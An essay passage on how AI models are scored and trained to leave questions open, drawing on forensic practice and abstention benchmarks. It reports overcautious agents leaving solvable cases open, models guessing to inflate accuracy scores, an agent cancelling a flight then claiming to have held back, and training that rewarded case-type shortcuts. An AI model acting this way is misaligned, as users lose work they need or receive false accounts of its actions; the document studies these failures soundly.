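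Other parts of the dispute are specific to criminal cases. An examiner usually has to work with the bullets that exist, whereas the shop can run its test for another month. The examiner also has no authority to decide the case, which is Biedermann and Kotsoglou's best argument for reporting only the strength of the evidence, but the shop owner may well want the analyst to recommend a decision. Finally, a criminal court treats a false identification as far worse than a missed one, while the owner may fear both kinds of mistake about equally.

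The largest difference is in how to apply Dror and Scurich's idea that "inconclusive" can itself be the right or wrong answer. In firearms work, they had to rely on a vote because nobody has written down how much agreement between two bullets is enough. A statistical analysis can have a verdict rule, so anyone can check a verdict against it without knowing the true effect or asking what other analysts would have written. If the shop's data don't rule out a worthwhile gain, "no effect" is unjustified even if the page later turns out to be useless.

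## Scoring and training models to leave questions open

In forensic science, an examiner's published error rate depends on how inconclusive findings are counted. For an AI model, the counting method can also affect the model's behavior, because developers use scores to choose and train models. A score that counts "inconclusive" as a failure will tend to produce models that always reach a conclusion.

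### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a mistake. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and three colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best policy under such grading, whatever the model believes about the answer. For example, a model that doesn't know someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it, so guessing scores higher on average than abstaining. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than it gave a passable answer containing a falsehood.

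OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the paper, compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last two rows of the table apply penalties to the published figures:

| Per 100 questions | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24 | 22 |
| Wrong | 75 | 26 |
| No answer | 1 | 52 |
| Score if a mistake costs nothing | 24 | 22 |
| Score if a mistake costs 1 point | −51 | −4 |
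| Score if a mistake costs 3 points | −201 | −56 |

Counting right answers alone puts o4-mini slightly ahead, although it made almost three times as many mistakes.

Kalai and his colleagues propose stating a penalty in the question itself. The model would be told to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 at 75%, and 9 at 90%. This is Chow's rule applied to exam scoring. With a penalty of 3, "I don't know" scores 1 point less than a right answer and a mistake scores 4 points less, so the model should answer only if its confidence is above 1 − 1/4, or 75%. The shop owner with the new checkout page, who wants 80% certainty before a roll-out, would set the penalty at 4.

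Stating the penalty for a wrong answer makes the grading less arbitrary. Without a stated penalty, a cautious model and a bold one may both be reasonable, and the score mostly shows which one happened to match the grader's preferences. A model that is told the penalty can adjust how readily it guesses on each test.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried this on four models from 2025. They also tried a simple precaution, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, with no penalty mentioned, the precaution looked like a step backwards:

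| | Right answers | Right, with precaution | Wrong answers | Wrong, with precaution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

A developer who looks only at the first two columns would reject a precaution that removed a third of Claude's mistakes and about two thirds of the other models'. When the question stated a penalty of 1 point, the precaution raised all four scores. Stating the penalty also helped without the precaution, raising Grok 4's average score under that penalty from 0.02 to 0.22.

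The models still guessed too much. With stated penalties of 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the precaution, so they would have scored higher by answering nothing. Kalai and colleagues also report that the precaution helped when the stated penalty was zero, but for that condition they used a different method instead, which picks the better of two answers and never abstains. The result therefore doesn't show that a careful model loses nothing when graded on accuracy.

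They acknowledge that real users rarely state a threshold. A research agent would usually have to infer one or ask. A model that has learned to obey a stated penalty may still guess when none is given.

### Two models and three scores

Every question in SimpleQA has an answer, so "I don't know" is at best a sensible way to avoid a mistake. In research, "the data don't settle this" can be the right conclusion. Scoring should give credit for it when it is, which requires a test with some questions that the data settle and some that they don't.

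Suppose a test has 60 questions that the supplied evidence can answer and 40 that it can't. Two models take it:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, right conclusion | 51 | 43 |
| Answerable, wrong conclusion | 9 | 2 |
| Answerable, left open | 0 | 15 |
| Unanswerable, drew a conclusion | 40 | 5 |
| Unanswerable, left open | 0 | 35 |

Model A wins on correct answers, 51 to 43.

A second score measures only how well a model decides whether to conclude. Model A concluded on all 60 answerable questions and all 40 unanswerable ones, so it was right to conclude on 100% of the first group and 0% of the second. Its balanced accuracy, the average of those two percentages, is 50%. Model B concluded on 45 of the 60 answerable questions (75%) and left 35 of the 40 unanswerable ones open (87.5%), so its balanced accuracy is about 81%. A model that never concluded would also get 50%, so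 a model can't score well by making the same choice every time.

The third score gives 1 point for a right conclusion, subtracts 1 for a wrong or unsupported one, and gives 0 for leaving a question open. Model A gets 51 − 49 = 2 points and Model B gets 43 − 7 = 36. Model B scores higher whenever the penalty is more than about 0.2 points.

Balanced accuracy doesn't measure whether the conclusions are right. If Model B had got 2 answers right and 43 wrong, it would still score 81%, while its points would fall to −46. Unlike balanced accuracy, the points depend on the mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. If all 100 questions were answerable and both models behaved as before, Model A would score 70 points and Model B 68. A test without unanswerable questions can therefore make Model A look better at analysis.

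Publishing how often a model leaves questions open is also not enough. Model B does so half the time, and so would a model that decided by tossing a coin. The forensic studies came to report inconclusive findings separately for same-gun and different-gun pairs, and the equivalent here is to report them separately for answerable and unanswerable questions. Model B leaves open 25% of answerable questions and 87.5% of unanswerable ones, while the coin-tossing model leaves open 50% of each.

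That leaves the 15 answerable questions on which Model B did not conclude. To find out why, a tester can run each of them ten times on several models. If every model leaves a question open in every run, the question is either hard or mislabelled as answerable. If only Model B leaves it open, Model B leaves questions open too readily. If Model B concludes in five runs out of ten, whether it concludes in any one run is largely chance.

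### Tests with unanswerable questions

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models, mostly from 2024, on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions rested on a false premise and some had no known answer. Others lacked a crucial detail, such as one that asked how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram without stating the dog's weight. The researchers made more by taking mathematics and science problems and deleting everything before the final question.

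Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than small ones. Two models trained to reason at length before answering abstained 24% less, on average, than the versions without that training. They often invented the missing information, and sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. Letting them reason for longer made their answers more accurate but generally made them abstain less. One likely cause is that this training uses only problems that have a correct answer and rewards models for reaching it.

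AbstentionBench mainly measures the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains, so a model that always abstained would get a perfect score. Kirichenko and colleagues checked for this and found that the models rarely abstained without reason. The model that graded the answers agreed with human labels 88% of the time, so small differences between models' scores mean little.

A year later, *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test for agents that use tools, with 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in each pair differ in a single detail, and the agent should complete one and decline or query the other. In one pair, for example, the agent is asked to write a briefing from the approved 2024 version of a policy document. In the task it should query, the file is labelled 2024 but the official register lists 2025. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles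 both tasks correctly, so always acting or always declining scores zero, and choosing at random scores at most 25%.

The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%. On average, the models handled 81% of the tasks they should complete and 59% of those they should not. Gemini 3.1 Pro was much better at completing tasks (91%) than at holding back (65%), while Opus did about equally well on both (77% and 79%). A model that completed one task of a pair was no more likely to hold back on the other, so being able to do the work doesn't seem to make a model better at judging when not to.

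Conflicting evidence was the hardest of the eight kinds of problem, with 28% of pairs right, and a missing tool was the easiest, with 67%. This is a bad sign for data analysis, where an agent often has to notice that two sources disagree. When the problem came to light only during the work, 74% of the failures happened after it had already appeared in a tool's output, so noticing the problem may not be the main difficulty.

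Liu and colleagues also distinguish ways of failing. In 18% of the tasks that called for abstention, the agent took no harmful action but never told the user that anything was wrong. In 3%, it acted first and then claimed to have held back, for instance by cancelling a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. A research agent can make the same mistake by publishing a result and adding its doubts later. Each model attempted each task only once. AI models wrote the tasks and assigned most of the grades, although human reviewers approved at least 94% of the pairs they sampled.

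### Investigations that may end without a cause

Both tests measure abstention but aren't designed to teach it. Bi and colleagues measured it and also tried to teach it, using investigations in which "undetermined" is sometimes the official finding. Their 731 cases come from transport and chemical-safety boards, the NTSB's aviation reports, US investigations of vehicle defects, and unusual events on the servers of a large internet company.

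The AI investigator starts with a question, a short brief, usually four pieces of evidence, and a list of neutral titles for the rest. The median case has 115 pieces of evidence and the largest has 682. In each turn, the investigator notes its current hypotheses and how the new evidence affects them, then requests up to twelve more items. It has 15 turns to either close the case, naming the cause and citing its evidence, or leave it open. For cases based on official reports, the right decision is the one the official investigators made.

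In one case, a small plane failed to climb on two take-offs and hit trees on the third. A later test found one weak cylinder, but nobody had supervised the test and the maintenance records were unavailable. The official finding was a partial loss of engine power for undetermined reasons. Before training, the small model Qwen3.5-9B attributed the accident to the engine and closed the case. Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote that the precise mechanical reason could not be determined, but still closed the case. After training, the small model left the case open and wrote that an unsupervised test does not establish an engine failure.

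An investigator could make many right decisions without reading any evidence, because the boards usually find a cause, while the NTSB and vehicle-defect files in this collection usually end without one. A rule that closes every board case and leaves every other case open gets 18 of the 23 solvable test cases and 36 of the 41 undetermined ones right, for a balanced accuracy of 83.0%. These 64 cases exclude the server incidents, which have no official finding. The researchers call this the source-only rule, and only one of the models they tested scored higher.

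They therefore use three tests:

- Decisions to close: They compare each model's balanced accuracy with the source-only rule. They also calculate it separately within each source, where the rule gets exactly 50%.
- Dependence on evidence: They remove the evidence that a conclusion rests on and see whether the model still closes the case. In a control version, they remove the same number of other items, so that a model can't pass just by noticing a thin file.
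- Quality of the report: A judge model, GPT-6 Sol, checks whether the cause is right, whether the report overstates the evidence, and whether an open report names what is missing.

A case about faulty side air bags shows how the second test works. The file contained 5,235 warranty claims, a manufacturer's campaign to repair defective connectors, and crash tests with the air bags disabled. When two unrelated items were removed, the trained model closed the case and identified the connectors as the cause. When the repair campaign and the crash tests were removed, it left the case open, because warranty claims alone don't prove why a part failed. The untrained model closed the case based on the warranty claims.

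### What fine-tuning changed

In the first stage of training, fine-tuning, the small model learned to imitate worked examples. GPT-6 Sol wrote the examples with access to the official report, and a program and a second review rejected most of them. The small model then trained on 545 investigations, some of which left the case open. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model investigated cases itself, and training made highly rewarded behaviour more likely.

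| | Closes solvable cases | Leaves undetermined cases open | Balanced accuracy | Balanced accuracy within sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained small model | 81% | 19% | 49.9% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 59% | 79.3% | 77.0% |
| After fine-tuning | 45% | 94% | 69.2% | 60.4% |
| After reinforcement learning | 81% | 85% | 83.3% | 74.1% |
| Source-only rule | 78% | 88% | 83.0% | 50.0% |

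Fine-tuning made the model so much more cautious that it left more than half of the solvable cases open. A version trained without the examples with open endings never left a case open. Without fine-tuning, the model kept closing undetermined cases even when its prompt asked for the same careful notes.

The reports improved more than the decisions did. In the table, the two overstatement columns show two judge models' verdicts on the same reports, and the last two columns come from GPT-6 Sol.

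| | Overstates (GPT-6 Sol) | Overstates (Claude Sonnet 5) | Names the right cause | Right cause, not overstated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained small model | 97% | 81% | 54% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 91% | 55% | 84% | 9% |
| After fine-tuning | 35% | 11% | 56% | 43% |
| After reinforcement learning | 38% | 20% | 62% | 36% |

Gemini was by far the best at finding causes, but GPT-6 Sol judged that 91% of Gemini's reports presented suggestive evidence as established. Gemini gave a definite conclusion in 17 of the 41 undetermined cases, and the fine-tuned small model left 15 of those 17 open. Fine-tuning hardly improved the small model's ability to find causes, but it made the model claim less.

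The share of overstated reports fell from 97% to 35% after fine-tuning, partly because 27% of the model's reports no longer made any claim about the cause. Such reports are unlikely to count as overstated. If none did, about half of the remaining reports were overstated, compared with virtually all before training. That is still a large improvement, but smaller than the overall drop.

The judges also differ on what counts as overstatement. In a sample of 50 reports, GPT-6 Sol found it in 70%, Claude Sonnet 5 in 28% and Grok 4.7 in 72%. GPT-6 Sol and Sonnet gave the same verdict on overstatement for only half the reports, although they agreed 88% of the time on whether the cause was right. All three judges found far less overstatement in the trained models, so the direction of the result is fairly reliable, but the 91% figure partly reflects a strict judge. GPT-6 Sol also wrote the training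 examples and may have favoured reports that resembled its own.

The fine-tuned model's decisions also followed the evidence more closely. It closed 52% of cases in the control version and 26% when the crucial evidence was removed. Gemini's rate fell from 100% to 93%, and the untrained model's from 93% to 87%. The crucial evidence was whatever GPT-6 Sol had cited in its answer, so other evidence may sometimes have justified closing a case anyway. This test used only 23 cases, and the true drop for the fine-tuned model could plausibly be from 9 to 44 percentage points.

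### Rewarding the decision alone

Bi and colleagues settled on a simple reward for reinforcement learning. The model got +1 if its decision to close a case or not matched the official decision and −1 if it didn't, with small deductions for faults such as citing evidence it had never opened. Balanced accuracy rose from 69.2% to 83.3%, because the model closed most of the solvable cases and still left most of the others open.

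However, the model's decisions depended less on the evidence than before. When the crucial evidence was removed, it closed 16 percentage points fewer cases than in the control version, compared with 26 before this stage. In the 20 cases where the removed evidence was least likely to appear elsewhere in the file, the drop shrank from 23 points to 5. The model also discussed alternative explanations in 17% of its reports, down from 38%. A reward for the decision doesn't distinguish a model that weighs the evidence from one that recognises the type of case, and recognition is often easier to learn. The gain within sources suggests that the model learned some of both.

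These figures call for caution because the test is small. Only five of the 23 solvable cases came from outside the safety boards, so the comparison within sources depends mainly on 23 board cases. On those cases, the difference between this model and Gemini could easily be due to chance. The researchers also chose which version of the model to keep partly by its results on 22 of the 64 test cases.

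An earlier version of the reward had failed badly. It added points to every attempt for the quality of the report, as scored by a judge model. Within ten training steps, the model being trained was closing only 17% of the solvable cases.

The collapse probably happened because the model attempts each case eight times, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If all eight wrongly leave a solvable case open, the simple reward gives them the same score, and the model learns nothing from them. But with points for quality, the best-written of the eight scores above average, so the model learns to write better reports that leave solvable cases open. When the researchers counted quality only for attempts with the right decision, the collapse disappeared, but balanced accuracy reached only 73.0%.

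The collapsed model almost never solved a case, yet of the trained versions the researchers compare, it had the lowest overstatement rate (19%) and the highest score for the quality of its conclusions. Someone choosing a model by those two numbers alone would therefore have picked it.

### Penalties that end in silence

Several research groups have trained models with rewards based on the stated penalties that Kalai and his colleagues propose for tests. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* how this can produce a model that answers nothing.

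Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and leaving a question open scores 0. The model should then answer only when it is more than 75% sure. If it is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 30% of the time on the rest, answering gains an average of 0.6 points per question in the first half and loses 1.8 in the second. The best policy is therefore to answer the first half and leave the second open. A model that answers everything loses an average of 0.6 points per question across the whole set.

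Training can improve that score in two ways. The model can learn to tell the two kinds of question apart, or it can answer both kinds less often. The second is easier if a single setting controls how often it answers all questions, because the losses on the hard half outweigh the gains on the easy half. The average score then rises from −0.6 towards zero, which looks like steady improvement to a developer watching the training curve.

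In principle, the model could recover later by learning which questions are easy. The mathematics shows why recovery is so slow. If the model answers with probability σ, and *v* is the internal number that sets this probability, training on one question changes *v* in proportion to

σ(1 − σ) × [*m* − β(*v* − *v*<sub>0</sub>)]

Here *m* is the average gain from answering. The second term in the square brackets is an anchor, with strength β, that developers add to keep the model near its starting point *v*<sub>0</sub>. The factor in front is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, but 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. The reward for answering an easy question and the anchor then have almost no effect on the model.

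A common way of calculating rewards also distorts the penalty for mistakes. Many developers compare each attempt's score with the average for a group of attempts at the same question, then divide the difference by the spread of the group's scores. If seven attempts in a group of eight abstain and one answers, the answer gets an adjusted score of +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, regardless of the size of the penalty. A penalty of 4.5 points should teach the model to answer only when it is more than 82% likely to be right, but once answers are rare, the model learns to answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right.

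The proofs cover simplified models, and an ordinary language model does not meet all their conditions. But Che and colleagues also saw the collapse in a small language model. Within ten training steps, it stopped answering questions it could still solve. In a single run with a larger model, the collapse eventually reversed.

Their remedy is to remove abstention from training. The model must answer every question and state a probability that it is right. It gets one reward for being right and another for an accurate probability, 1 − (*y* − *c*)², where *c* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model is right 70% of the time, a stated 70% gets 0.79 on average and a stated 95% gets 0.73, so overstating its confidence lowers its reward. The threshold applies only when someone uses the model. In the experiments, this raised coverage, accuracy and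 calibration together. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) also trains models to reason about their uncertainty.

A stated probability also lets each reader set the threshold, whereas training with a fixed penalty would build one into the agent. But the method requires knowing whether each answer was right, and an undetermined accident has no known cause to check the answer against. The agent could instead state the probability that the evidence is sufficient, which could be scored against the official finding.

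The reward that worked for Bi and colleagues avoids the collapse in a different way, by penalising a case wrongly left open as much as a case wrongly closed. The training also drew equally on cases with sufficient and insufficient evidence, so a model that always concluded or never concluded would average zero. A model could average above zero only by telling the two kinds of case apart. This works only if someone has already decided, for every training case, whether the evidence is sufficient.

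Such labels are expensive, and they can be wrong. For the server incidents, GPT-6 Sol supplied the labels while it could see another system's diagnosis. When it investigated 39 of the test incidents it had labelled solvable under the normal rules, it closed only five. A model trained on labels like these may learn to be confident about cases that the evidence doesn't settle.

### Signs that an agent leaves too much open

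An agent that over-uses "inconclusive" is easy to spot in a test with labelled questions, because it leaves a large share of the answerable ones open. Most other figures improve, since the agent makes fewer mistakes, overstates less, and gets nearly every undetermined case right. Offering an "insufficient data" option did not by itself cause over-use in the agents that Zhang and Li tested, but training can, and the habit can spread to subjects the training did not cover.

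The fine-tuned investigator left 55% of the solvable cases open in its main test. On 18 solvable software faults of a kind it had not trained on, it left every one open, while the untrained model closed 94%. Reinforcement learning had fixed the problem on familiar cases but barely helped here, and the model closed only 7%. A company that had checked the fine-tuned investigator only on accident reports and then used it on its own software would have received careful reports with no diagnosis.

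When a model is in use, nobody knows which questions are answerable, so users have to rely on indirect signs, such as what a report lists as missing when it leaves a question open. In one crash that official investigators had solved, an engine failed when the pilot switched to the left fuel tank. The file showed that an unguarded valve had been left on, and that fuel from the left tank could reach the engine only with the valve off. The fine-tuned model misread the valve test and left the case open. After reinforcement learning, the model read the test correctly but still called the valve's role unproven. A reader who checked the listed doubts against the file would have found the answer.

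Such a check is often impossible because the reports are too vague. The fine-tuned model named specific missing evidence in only 32% of its open reports, while Gemini did so in all of its own. After reinforcement learning, the evidence the small model described as missing was actually absent from the file in only 54% of its open reports. An agent that asks for payment records already in the shop's folder has probably stopped too early. If agents had to name the missing item and where it might be, a program could easily catch this mistake by searching the folder before anyone reads the report.

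Another sign is how much an agent read before it stopped. In files with more than 100 pieces of evidence, the fine-tuned investigator opened only 30 to 40. That can be enough if it picks well, but an open verdict is weak evidence that the file can't settle the question when the agent left most of it unread.

Users can also mix old questions with known answers into the agent's ordinary work, as the Houston crime laboratory does with its mock cases. The shop could resubmit an earlier test whose result later sales confirmed, renaming the pages so that the agent can't recognise it. If the agent reports several such tests as inconclusive, the owner should lower its threshold for answering or retrain it. If it answers them all correctly but still reports the test of the new checkout page as inconclusive, the owner has good reason to run that test for longer.
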